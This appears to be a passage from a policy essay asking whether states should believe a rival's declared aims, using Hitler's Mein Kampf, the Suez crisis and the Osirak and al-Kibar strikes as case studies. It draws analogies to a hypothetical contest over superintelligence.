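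Other researchers have replaced the human players with AI models. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute and argue that the causes of escalation in such games are still unknown. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times with one sentence changed, which would be a good way to measure how a declaration affects that model, but not how it would affect a president. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, value games with human players for revealing how and why people reach their decisions.

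No published study appears to have isolated how declared AI ambitions affect a rival government. An experiment could give officials the same file on country A's chips, budgets and laboratories, and vary only what its president says: nothing, a promise to lead, a promise to dominate, or a promise to stop every other country from building superintelligence. It could then repeat the test with a file showing a much weaker program, with only some rented chips. If officials still recommended sabotage after the strongest promise, that would be evidence that a speech can cause a crisis without a capability behind it. The evidence would be limited, because officials in an exercise know that A cannot retaliate.

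## Do the dismissed declarations of the 1930s show that stated aims should be believed?

People who think a state should believe a rival leader's stated aims usually point to Adolf Hitler. He published his aims in *Mein Kampf* (1925–26), became chancellor of Germany in January 1933 and started a European war in September 1939. The usual lesson is that foreign governments could have stopped him with little sacrifice if they had taken the book seriously.

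### A warning from the Berlin embassy

On April 26, 1933, the British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Horace Rumbold, sent London a long dispatch about *Mein Kampf*. The British Cabinet's *The German Danger* (1936), a confidential collection of embassy reports, includes the full text. Rumbold wrote that Hitler believed nations exist to fight and die out if they stop. Hitler therefore wanted Germany to bring Europe's scattered Germans into one state, recover its lost provinces by force, deal with its enemies one at a time, and look to Russia and the Baltic states for new territory.

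Rumbold thought Hitler had been frank in *Mein Kampf* because in 1925 he had so little chance of taking power. Rumbold wrote that Hitler, now in office, "would probably be glad to suppress every copy," and predicted that his government would repeatedly profess peace while it rearmed. But a politician far from power can also exaggerate freely, since nobody expects him to carry out his program. Rumbold admitted he did not know how far Hitler would put his "fantastic proposals" into effect, and noted that the Nazis had already dropped several points of their original party program.

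Rumbold therefore relied heavily on what Hitler had done since January. The new government had persecuted Jews, as the book led him to expect, crushed the left-wing parties and muzzled the press. The embassy's military attaché described arrangements to train German males from the age of 12 until they were too old to serve in the field. Rumbold could explain these measures only as preparation for a time when Germany's adversaries could no longer interfere. Even so, he recommended only that Germany's neighbors be vigilant and perhaps decide earlier than planned how to respond. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Rumbold Dispatch*, a short museum summary, omits his doubts, so the warning sounds more certain there than it did in 1933.

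### Promises of peace

Rumbold was right about the rearmament. In March 1935 Germany announced conscription, openly breaking the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which had limited its army to 100,000 men. He was also right about Germany's claims to want peace, which its later actions contradicted one after another.

| Hitler's public statement | What Germany did later |
|---|---|
| May 1933: Germany would disband its armed forces if its neighbors did the same | Left the Disarmament Conference and the League of Nations (October 1933) |
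| May 1935: Germany would not annex Austria and would keep its troops out of the Rhineland, its demilitarized western border region | Sent troops into the Rhineland (March 1936) and annexed Austria (March 1938) |
| March 1936: Germany had no territorial demands in Europe | Annexed Austria and then the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia (1938) |
| September 1938: The Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe | Occupied Prague (March 1939) |

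An observer in 1935 who decided to believe Hitler's declarations would have had to choose between Mein Kampf, a ten-year-old book that called for conquest, and his recent speeches as head of government, which promised peace. The speeches were more official and more specific, but they were weak evidence, because an aggressive Germany that needed time to rearm would have promised peace as readily as a peaceful one.

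The sincere tone of Hitler's radio speech on leaving the League impressed Sir Eric Phipps, who had replaced Rumbold in 1933. Phipps remained skeptical mainly because of Hitler's record. The Bavarian government had accused Hitler of breaking his word of honor in 1923, and Phipps evidently thought Hitler had also broken a recent promise to the Italian ambassador about propaganda in Austria.

In November 1933 Phipps considered something close to the argument that a declaration should trigger action. If governments regarded Hitler only as the author of *Mein Kampf*, he wrote, they would "logically be bound" to wage a preventive war, which the French and the Poles had half-heartedly urged on each other that spring. Phipps didn't want war, so he suggested getting Hitler to sign an agreement that he might feel obliged to honor. The danger of war was a good reason to look for another policy, but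 it had no bearing on whether Hitler still meant what he had written.

A red line against declarations would have done little to stop Hitler. Most of his frank statements about conquest dated from before he took office. If Britain had threatened to respond to any official German claim to foreign territory, he could have avoided triggering a response for years with the same speeches he actually gave.

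Hitler set out his plans most plainly in private. On November 5, 1937, he told his war and foreign ministers and the heads of the army, navy and air force that Germany must conquer more territory by 1943–45, starting with Austria and Czechoslovakia. His military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote the minutes five days later, according to World War II Database's *Hossbach Memorandum* (1937). The minutes became public when Allied prosecutors presented them at the Nuremberg trial in November 1945. The trial transcript on the history site PHDN (1945) records that Hitler wanted his remarks treated as his last will if he died.

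Even these minutes are an uncertain guide to what Hitler had decided. Wright and Stafford's *A Blueprint for World War* traces the meeting to a steel shortage. The service chiefs had pressed for the meeting because rearmament was falling behind schedule. German History Docs' introduction to *Zusammenfassung des Treffens Hitlers mit den Befehlshabern der Streitkräfte* (1937) notes that Hitler made the date of the war depend on the economy, rearmament and events abroad. A British spy at the meeting would have learned his aims but not when he would act on them.

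### What British ministers believed

The British government split over Hitler because of vivid impressions and existing beliefs, which Yarhi-Milo found shape leaders' judgments generally. In April 1934, Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, urged ministers to "listen to the Germans themselves." He drew on Hitler's writings, daily German speeches and broadcasts, and the militarization of German society. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler was determined to revise the borders of Eastern Europe soon. Most ministers still thought Germany was opportunistic and had limited aims.

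Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, kept that view even after the annexation of Austria. He told colleagues that seizing all of Czechoslovakia "could not be in accordance with Herr Hitler's policy," because the policy was to bring Germans into the Reich and leave other nationalities out. Chamberlain believed one of Hitler's stated aims, the union of all Germans, and used it to rule out another, the conquest of territory in the east. Rumbold had reported both aims in his dispatch five years earlier.

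Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler in September 1938 strengthened this belief. He wrote to his sister that despite the hardness in Hitler's face, he seemed to be a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word." Some members of the Cabinet thought Hitler's history of broken promises was better evidence. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, also began to doubt him during the Sudetenland crisis, because Hitler had conceded nothing and was dictating terms as though he had already won a war.

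Nevile Henderson, who became ambassador to Berlin in 1937, decided in advance that he would not believe Germany had aggressive intentions toward Britain unless it went back on the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the size of the German fleet. Setting such a test beforehand makes it harder to explain away bad news, but this one was poor because Hitler renounced the agreement only in April 1939, six weeks after his troops had entered Prague.

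The chiefs of staff, who judged Germany mainly by counting its weapons, also made mistakes. They did not expect Germany to seek the whole of Czechoslovakia, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the military attaché in Berlin reported that Germany would probably go to war in the autumn of 1939, because its army would then be at its most efficient. He was right about the date, and he based his prediction on the state of the army rather than on Hitler's statements.

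### Deceived, or buying time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and made concessions mainly to postpone a war they expected. This conflicts with the usual lesson, which assumes that disbelief kept Britain from acting. By the time of the Rhineland crisis, British leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favor and that rearmament could reverse it by the end of the decade. If that is right, the Cabinet might have let the German troops stay in March 1936 even if it had fully believed the aims stated in *Mein Kampf*.

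Some of the evidence fits this argument well. On January 17, 1936, seven weeks before those troops moved, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden circulated the embassy reports, including Rumbold's dispatch, to his colleagues. In his covering note he accepted most of the warning, writing that Hitler was steadily following "pre-ordained lines" toward making Germany the dominant power in Europe. He was unsure only about the form and direction of its expansion. But he recommended nothing more forceful than completing Britain's rearmament and considering whether it could still reach some accommodation with Germany.

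Chamberlain's words are harder to reconcile with Ripsman and Levy's thesis that Britain was buying time. He had little reason to deceive his sister about Hitler, and on March 18, 1939, three days after the occupation of Prague, he told the Cabinet that until the previous week the government had assumed the dictators' aims were limited. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) continued the argument over the thesis in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s*. On balance, buying time seems to describe Eden's policy in 1936 well, but it describes Chamberlain's beliefs less well at Munich, where Britain and France agreed to give Hitler the Sudetenland.

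*When states appease* attributes Chamberlain's policy partly to domestic politics. He had to reduce the danger from Germany, but his party and the voters gave him strong reasons to spend money at home, and appeasement let him attempt both. Reading *Mein Kampf* more closely would not have removed those pressures, though it might have made him more willing to resist them.

Believing Hitler would probably have helped most in 1933. If ministers had accepted Rumbold's warning then and begun to rearm at once, Britain might have gained two or three years of preparation, and it could have done so without threatening anyone.

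### The declarations that people remember

*Mein Kampf* is famous because Hitler acted on so much of it. Historians looking for the causes of a war search for earlier warnings and often find them, but they have much less reason to study the threats and boasts of leaders who never started one. The remembered cases are therefore not a fair sample of all declarations.

Suppose that 200 leaders announce plans for conquest and 10 of them later start a major war. A historian who begins with the 10 wars will find an ignored declaration every time and may conclude that leaders mean what they say. But a government that has just heard such a declaration faces only a 1 in 20 chance that the leader will start a major war. To judge A's president, B needs to know how often such declarations are followed by war, and the 1930s provide only one of the cases needed to calculate that.

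Francis Matthews, the US secretary of the navy, publicly called for preventive war against the Soviet Union in August 1950, in a declaration now largely forgotten. New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) recounts that many military officers, academics and commentators shared his view. NSC 68, a secret American strategy paper written that April, had warned that within four years the Soviets would have enough atomic weapons and bombers to be tempted into a surprise attack. But Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected preventive war. A Soviet analyst who had learned from *Mein Kampf* to believe hostile declarations could have taken Matthews's speech as grounds for striking first, and the United States, unlike Germany in 1933, already had the weapons for such a war.

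In hindsight, the people who gave the warnings can also look more resolute than they were. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures," but according to New America, nobody of stature in Britain supported a preventive war. Winston Churchill said ten years later that he had seen it all coming, and he did become more alarmed than most politicians as the 1930s went on, but in 1936 he was no more prepared than Eden to start a war.

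New America compares the Rhineland with North Korea in 1994, when US Defense Secretary William Perry urged airstrikes on its nuclear facilities, warning that North Korea would be producing a dozen bombs a year within two or three years. President Clinton declined, and North Korea first tested a nuclear device 12 years later. Whether Clinton's restraint will look wise or disastrous depends largely on what North Korea does with its weapons, which nobody could have known in 1994.

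Because of the selection problem, a government cannot use Hitler's example to estimate how often such declarations are sincere. The problem doesn't prove that most are empty, and even a 1 in 20 chance of a war like his could justify an effective response with few drawbacks.

### "Nasser's *Mein Kampf*"

The Suez crisis began in July 1956, when President Nasser of Egypt nationalized the company that ran the canal. A day later Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, called him "an Asiatic Mussolini" in his diary, as History News Network reports. The following week Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that Nasser's conduct was exactly what Britain had encountered from Mussolini and Hitler. Gaitskell later became a fierce critic of the government's policy, so making the comparison did not always mean supporting war.

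Nasser had also written a book, *The Philosophy of the Revolution*, which the French premier, Guy Mollet, called Nasser's *Mein Kampf*. Time's *Role in Search of a Hero* reported that it had become required reading in Western foreign ministries. Time thought the comparison went too far, though it also described Nasser as "intoxicated with vast ambitions." In the extracts it published, Nasser wrote that the Arab world contained a role "in search of a hero" and that only Egypt could play it. He wanted to awaken the region's strength and create a great power, and he counted oil among the Arabs' advantages. These ambitions were large, but they fell far short of the aim in *Mein Kampf* of seizing farmland in Russia.

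Martinet (1956) deplored the comparison with Hitler in *Munich is not on the Nile*, an article published in a French weekly within a week of the nationalization. But Eden, by now prime minister, held to the lesson of the 1930s. About a month before the invasion, he wrote in *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower* that Nasser was in Russian hands "just as Mussolini was in Hitler's" and argued that trying to placate Nasser would be equally useless.

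Eisenhower had already replied to this argument. In a September letter quoted in History Learning's *Dwight Eisenhower and Suez*, he agreed with Eden about Nasser's "intentions and purposes" but disagreed about how Arabs would react to the West's possible responses. Eden feared that a long dispute would make Nasser an Arab hero, while Eisenhower worried that an attack would rally Arabs behind him. *Consequences of the Suez Crisis in the Arab World* (Khalidi, 1991) recounts that Nasser emerged from the failed invasion as the foremost leader of Arab nationalism. The invasion helped him win the role he had described in his book.

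Eden was right that Nasser wanted to lead the Arab world. Nasser later joined Egypt to Syria for three years and sent an army to Yemen. But Eden was wrong to treat an ambition for regional leadership as a program of conquest like Hitler's, much as *Superintelligence Strategy* treated a call for "AGI leadership" as a plan for strategic monopoly. He also gave too little weight to the difference in strength. Germany in 1938 could threaten all of Europe, while Egypt in 1956 could not hold the Sinai against Israel for more than a few days.

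The comparison with Hitler was only one reason for the war. The Spectator's *The attitude of France* (1959) notes that Mollet's government was already determined to crush Nasser because he had supported the Algerian rebellion against French rule. Reviewing Eden's memoirs, The Spectator (1960) objected that Eden had to make Nasser look like Hitler to justify what he had done, and pointed out that Britain's Iraqi ally Nuri es-Said was a dictator too. The British and French governments may have used Nasser's book partly to justify in public a war they wanted for other reasons. But Macmillan had no public to persuade when he made his comparison in a private diary.

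Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to fight in Vietnam, helps explain why such comparisons are so powerful. Khong argues that policymakers use analogies to define a situation, judge the stakes and find a course of action, and then to assess whether that action would succeed, whether it is moral and what dangers it carries. Calling a crisis "another Munich" implies a judgment on all of these at once, namely that the opponent is an insatiable aggressor, that the whole region is at stake, and that firmness now is both right and safer than delay. People who accept the label may never examine these judgments separately.

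Khong found that officials often chose analogies because of superficial resemblances and kept using them after colleagues had pointed out important differences. He also found that the Korean War influenced the choice of strategy in Vietnam more than Munich did. Still, according to the defense scholar Jeffrey Record, no historical event has had more influence than Munich on American decisions to use force since the Second World War.

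### A cheaper threat before 1936

If threatening Hitler was ever low-risk, it was before his troops entered the Rhineland. In January 1934 Phipps advised London that Germany was still weak enough for "a united front abroad" to stop it, but that soon even a threat of force would not. He wrote that cautious Germans had expected an occupation, sanctions or a blockade if the country returned to nationalism, but nothing had happened when the Nazis took power or left the League. Each success made the next risk look smaller. British military estimates supported his view of German weakness. Until 1935 observers expected the Allies to have a comfortable advantage on land, at sea and in the air, but by the fall of 1936 British intelligence regarded Germany as the stronger power.

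The earlier decision rule, under which a state acts if p > C / (s × L), shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an effective threat in 1934 would have done Britain and France a harm (C) of 5 and had an even chance (s) of preventing a loss (L) of 100. They should have made the threat if they saw more than a 10 percent chance (p) that Hitler meant to conquer his neighbors. If the harm had risen to 40 by 1938 and the other figures had stayed the same, the threshold would have been 80 percent. Ministers had better evidence of his intentions by then, but they would also have needed much stronger evidence to justify a threat.

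A threat in 1934 might only have delayed Hitler. Phipps expected that Hitler, if vigorously opposed, would avoid a break, play for time and try to divide his opponents, perhaps falling back on the longer program in *Mein Kampf*. Phipps also guessed that Germany would not deliberately risk war for at least a decade, but it took that risk in less than six years. The united front Phipps wanted did not exist, as Flandin discovered when he asked for British support in 1936.

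If Britain and France had made such a threat, they could have directed it at conscription, arms production or troops in the Rhineland without mentioning *Mein Kampf*, although the book would have helped them understand what the new army was for. Hitler's stated aims alone did not set him apart from earlier German leaders. Phipps observed that the politicians of the 1920s had much the same ultimate aims, including union with Austria and new borders in the east. Gustav Stresemann, their best-known foreign minister, had hoped to achieve these aims through compromise, while Hitler had written that Germany must use force and was now building the army to do it.

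## Was the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor justified by Iraq's stated intent?

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that French engineers were building near Baghdad. The raid lasted less than two minutes and destroyed the reactor before it had started operating. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, told reporters that without the raid, "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people," according to Time's *Attack*. He also claimed that Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had openly stated the reactor's purpose.

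### A research reactor with French guards

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from making nuclear weapons and subjected its reactors to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the mid-1970s it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a research reactor cooled by ordinary water. Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that this model was poorly suited to making plutonium. Italy supplied "hot cells," shielded rooms in which technicians could separate plutonium from used fuel.

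Iraq could have tried to make a bomb directly from the reactor's fuel. France had promised 72 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for three or four bombs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *That Israeli raid on the Iraqi reactor*. But a bomb needed about 20 kilograms, and France planned to send only 12 at a time. France also irradiated the fuel beforehand to make it dangerous to handle.

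Iraq's other option was to place ordinary uranium in or around the reactor core, where neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. Experts disagreed widely about how fast this would produce plutonium. The estimates below come from Reiter, and the last column assumes that a bomb needs 7 kilograms of plutonium and that nobody stops the work.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 7 kg |
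|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 7 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 3.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | Under 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | Under 1 year |

Somebody probably would have stopped Iraq from using Osirak to make plutonium for a bomb. According to Reiter, collecting enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of heavy, radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France could have refused to send more.

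Israel had some reason to doubt these safeguards. Soon after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iranian planes bombed the site, and Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months. Iraqi troops had also entered the complex in large numbers. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), American diplomats in Washington cabled Paris on October 11 to ask whether French officials still had access to the fuel. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

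Yuval Ne'eman, a former scientific director of Israel's atomic energy commission, thought Iraq could modify the reactor in about six weeks to produce one to three bombs' worth of plutonium a year. He agreed that inspectors would notice immediately. "But what could they have done then?" he asked. The IAEA could not enforce its rules, and Iraq could leave the treaty with 90 days' notice. This was a better argument for the raid than any claim that Iraq could build a bomb in secret, though Ne'eman understated how much Iraq depended on French fuel.

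### The "Zionist enemy" quotation

The Israeli government explained the raid in a statement that the Jewish Virtual Library reprints as *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981). It cited intelligence from unnamed sources and remarks it attributed to Saddam. The government wrote that Israel would be the target of Iraq's bombs and that "this was clearly announced by the ruler of Iraq." After Iran attacked the reactor, Saddam had supposedly stressed that the attack was in vain because Iraq was building the reactor against Israel alone.

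At a press conference on June 9, Begin read out a version of this remark from a Baghdad newspaper. It told Iranians not to fear the reactor, which was "not intended to be used against Iran, but against the Zionist enemy." Time described the passage as a statement issued by Iraq and did not attribute it to Saddam personally.

Later that month, the Israeli newspaper Yediot Achronot reported that the Foreign Ministry had told all its missions abroad to stop using the quotation. Begin had apparently taken it from the Iraqi press, and officials had realized they had no direct quotation from any Iraqi leader and no proof that Saddam had said it. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency relayed the report in *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics*.

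The ministry's reported instruction does not show that anyone invented the line. The Iraqi government controlled the press, so a newspaper could have printed something close to official thinking without quoting Saddam. But Begin's government could not support its public claim that Saddam had "clearly announced" his target.

The quotation would be hard to interpret even if it were authentic. Iran had just bombed the reactor, and Iraq wanted to deter another attack. Telling Iranians that the reactor threatened someone else would have served that purpose whether or not Iraq planned to build a bomb. But the remark could also have led France to withhold fuel and Israel to attack, so if Saddam really made it, it would be stronger evidence of his intent than routine denunciations of Israel.

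Two other Iraqi statements had clearer origins, though neither mentioned Osirak. In 1977 Naim Haddad, a senior member of Iraq's ruling council, told an Arab League meeting that "the Arabs must get an atom bomb." In July 1978 Saddam told Newsweek that a Palestinian state must replace Israel, and he agreed when asked whether war was the only solution.

Reiter also quotes Saddam, then vice president, as saying publicly in September 1975 that, whatever its declared purpose, the purchase of the French reactors was "the first actual step in the production ..." If he said this, it was far more incriminating than the line Begin read out, but the Israeli government's statement did not include it. Reiter takes the quotation from a book by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, so it too is secondhand.

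### What the words added

The disputed quotation was a public justification for the raid, not its trigger, because Israel had been trying to stop the project long before the quotation could have appeared. Israeli agents blew up reactor parts in France in April 1979, and according to the RAND study *Striking First*, Begin concluded that same spring that an attack was necessary. The cabinet approved the raid in October 1980 by 10 votes to 6. Ministers disagreed mainly about how much diplomatic damage it would do, since few doubted that Saddam was hostile.

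Israeli officials were less sure how soon Iraq could have a bomb. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, wanted to keep looking for a peaceful solution because he thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material. Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one or two years.

A rough calculation shows why a declaration could not settle this disagreement. Suppose Israel put the chance that Iraq wanted a bomb at 80 percent, and the chance that it could get one out of Osirak before France or the inspectors stopped it at 20 percent. The chance of an Osirak bomb was then 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent. If Saddam's supposed announcement made Israel 95 percent sure that he wanted a bomb, the chance of an Osirak bomb would rise only to 19 percent. But if Israel instead discovered a hidden laboratory that raised Iraq's chance of getting a bomb out of the reactor to 60 percent, the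 overall chance would rise to 48 percent.

Begin claimed that a hidden laboratory lay 130 feet under the reactor, then changed the depth to 13 feet. The head of France's atomic energy commission called the story "a fabrication" and said workers were openly building the room for neutron experiments. Israeli military experts told the newspaper Maariv they knew of no such secret facility.

Begin's explanation of the timing was also doubtful. He said the reactor would start up in July or September, and that bombing it after that would spread lethal radioactivity over Baghdad. The French technicians said it would not start until the end of the year, and an American congressional analysis found that bombing a working reactor would be very unlikely to cause lethal exposure in the city. Israel had an election due on June 30, and Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, asked whether the election had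 determined the date of the strike. France had also just elected a new president, François Mitterrand, who favored tighter controls on nuclear exports, and Israel could have waited a few months to see what he would do.

### Resolution 487

On June 19, 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The council recognized Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, had spent much of his speech to the UN Security Council (1981) describing Israel's suspected weapons program.

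The United States opposed sanctions and delayed the delivery of four F-16s to Israel for only about two months. In hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), Acting Secretary of State Walter Stoessel said that Iraq had "made no secret of its enmity toward Israel" and that Washington had serious misgivings about where the Iraqi program was heading. He still thought that Israel had not exhausted its diplomatic options. The Reagan administration thus accepted much of what Israel said about Iraqi hostility but condemned the attack anyway.

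### What Saddam said in private

American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records during and after the 2003 invasion, and some of them support Begin's fears much better than his own evidence did. In a 1978 speech to military officials, Saddam said that if Arab armies without nuclear weapons advanced on Israel, Israel would threaten to use its own and the Arabs would have to stop. If Iraq also had the bomb, he said, the two threats would cancel out and "the conventional armies" could fight on.

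Saddam returned to the idea at a meeting of senior officials on March 27, 1979. He wanted a long war of attrition in which Iraq and its allies would retake "each meter" of the land that Israel had captured in 1967. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) concludes that in these records Saddam makes a far more persuasive case for an Israeli preventive attack than Israeli officials could have. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) likewise finds that he wanted nuclear weapons partly for Iraq's security, but that his main objectives were offensive.

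The records do not confirm everything Begin said. He warned that Saddam "would not hesitate" to drop atomic bombs on Israeli cities, but Saddam told his officials that Iraq would use its weapon only if Israel attacked Iraqi or Syrian civilians. That policy would still have been dangerous, since Israel might have used its own nuclear weapons if it was losing a long war. Saddam had not thought through how to supply an army on the Golan Heights or why Israel would hold back. But he was capable of starting a war with little preparation, as he did against Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990.

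The records also do not link Saddam's plan to Osirak. At the 1979 meeting, he proposed asking "our Soviet friends" for a single weapon. An Israeli spy in the room would have learned that Saddam wanted the bomb and why, but not whether the French reactor could produce one, so Saguy and Begin would still have disagreed about how many years Israel had.

Begin was therefore largely right about Saddam's intentions, although his best-known public evidence for them was poor. As with Hitler, a government that relied on official statements would have underestimated the danger, because Iraq officially claimed its program was peaceful.

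### Delay or acceleration?

Many American officials came to regard the raid as a success. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israelis for making that war easier. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the delay at several years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, points out that Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was harder to produce, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began.

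Reiter thinks the strike did little to delay an Iraqi bomb. He argues that Osirak would have produced little plutonium and that inspectors would have caught Iraq diverting it. Iraqi scientists would also have faced other problems with or without the reactor, such as shaping the explosives that set off a bomb, and they had not solved these by 1991.

The raid also seems to have made Saddam more determined. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and "learn how to deceive" the inspectors. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000 more. David Albright, a former weapons inspector,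 estimates that Iraq would have had enough material for two bombs by 1995.

According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had left the country, gave the same figures on CNN in 2003. Hamza's credibility is disputed, and Albright, who once wrote an article with him, came to believe he exaggerated his experiences. The journalist Bob Woodward puts the covert program at 5,000 people. The program clearly grew a lot, but the exact figures are unreliable, and some of the growth might have happened even without the raid, during Iraq's eight-year war with Iran.

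Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), goes further than Reiter. Using new Iraqi sources, she argues that the raid triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist." She accepts that the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. The political scientist Richard Betts had argued in 2006 that there was no evidence the raid had delayed the program and that it might have sped it up.

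A leader can want a bomb for years before he gives scientists the money and orders to build one, so Saddam's private remarks don't necessarily contradict her claim that Iraq had no earlier weapons program. Hamza claimed that Saddam gave scientists such an order in December 1979, but another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, dated the weapons program to the months after the raid. If Khadduri is right, Saddam wanted a bomb in 1981 but had little plan for building one, and the raid helped lead him to make one.

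The decision rule p > C / (s × L), where s is the share of the danger that the raid removed, shows how much this dispute matters. Suppose the raid did Israel 5 units of harm, since Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate, and an Iraqi bomb would have done 100. If the raid removed 90 percent of the danger, a 6 percent chance of an Osirak bomb was enough to justify it. If it removed 20 percent, the chance had to be 25 percent. The disputed quotation, which raised the chance from 16 to 19 percent in the example, would not have changed whether the raid was justified in either case. If the raid increased the danger, as Braut-Hegghammer's findings suggest it did in the long run, even certainty about Saddam's intentions would not have justified it.

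Israel also benefited from an event it could not have predicted, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The war and inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear program before the centrifuges were ready. If Saddam had not made that mistake, people might now remember the Osirak raid as the reason Iraq got the bomb.

### The Begin doctrine and al-Kibar

The Israeli government ended its 1981 statement by promising not to allow any enemy "to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people." This promise became known as the Begin doctrine. According to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*, Begin soon made clear that Israel would destroy nuclear installations in any Arab country if it decided they could produce weapons for use against Israel.

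Under this doctrine, a state's hostility helps identify it as an enemy, but Israel acts when that enemy is developing nuclear weapons. Wertman (2022), in *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, describes the threat as coming from states "openly committed" to Israel's destruction. An enemy can therefore provoke an Israeli attack without saying anything about nuclear weapons.

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, that Syria had never declared to inspectors. American intelligence officials said the following year that it was a nearly finished gas-graphite reactor, the type France had refused to sell Iraq, and that North Korea had helped build it. Syria denied that it was a reactor. Israel had no Syrian boast of nuclear ambitions to cite and did not look for one. It said nothing officially about the raid until 2018.

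Syria's secrecy was better evidence of its intent than a speech would have been, because a government that wanted a reactor for research or electricity had little reason to hide it. But American officials had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program, since they had not found a plant for separating plutonium. Israel had stronger physical evidence than it had at Osirak, but it still had to infer Syria's intent.

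### One reactor and many data centers

Osirak was a single building that served no customers, and Iraq could not replace it without France, which never rebuilt it. State A has several AI companies and many data centers. If B destroyed one data center, A's developers could resume from saved copies elsewhere. B would also cut off businesses and hospitals that used the same computers. Control over the supply of advanced chips would be the nearest equivalent to France's control over the fuel, but B could use it only if A depended on foreign suppliers.

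Analysts in 1981 also knew what an atomic bomb was and roughly how much plutonium it required. The Israeli and American estimates of Osirak's output differed by a factor of eight, but they were estimates of the same quantity, and inspectors could count fuel rods. B's analysts have no comparable figure for the computing power that would give A a strategic monopoly. They may be tempted to rely more on what A's president says, even though his statements can't substitute for a technical estimate any better than Saddam's could.

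B would also risk more by attacking than Israel did. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting a larger neighbor, so Israel could expect to escape serious retaliation. B would be attacking a major power at peace, possibly a nuclear-armed one. In the decision rule, raising C from 5 to 50, with L at 100 and s at 0.9, raises the threshold from 6 percent to 56 percent.

The differing transcripts of Trump's remarks about "super intelligence" suggest that B could easily repeat Begin's mistake with the quotation. The Israeli Foreign Ministry reportedly withdrew its quotation within weeks, but the air force had already destroyed the reactor.

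## What happened when weapons claims went beyond capabilities?

The reactor Israel bombed at Osirak existed, but other claims about weapons went beyond what existed. Between 1957 and 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of a missile force he had hardly begun to build. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq truthfully said it no longer had.

### Khrushchev's missile boasts

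The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Both achievements were real, but Khrushchev soon claimed much more. Time's *Shooting Match* reported an interview in which he said that Soviet missiles "cannot be stopped" and challenged the United States to a rocket contest like a rifle match. He bragged that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages." On February 5, 1959, he announced that the country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs.

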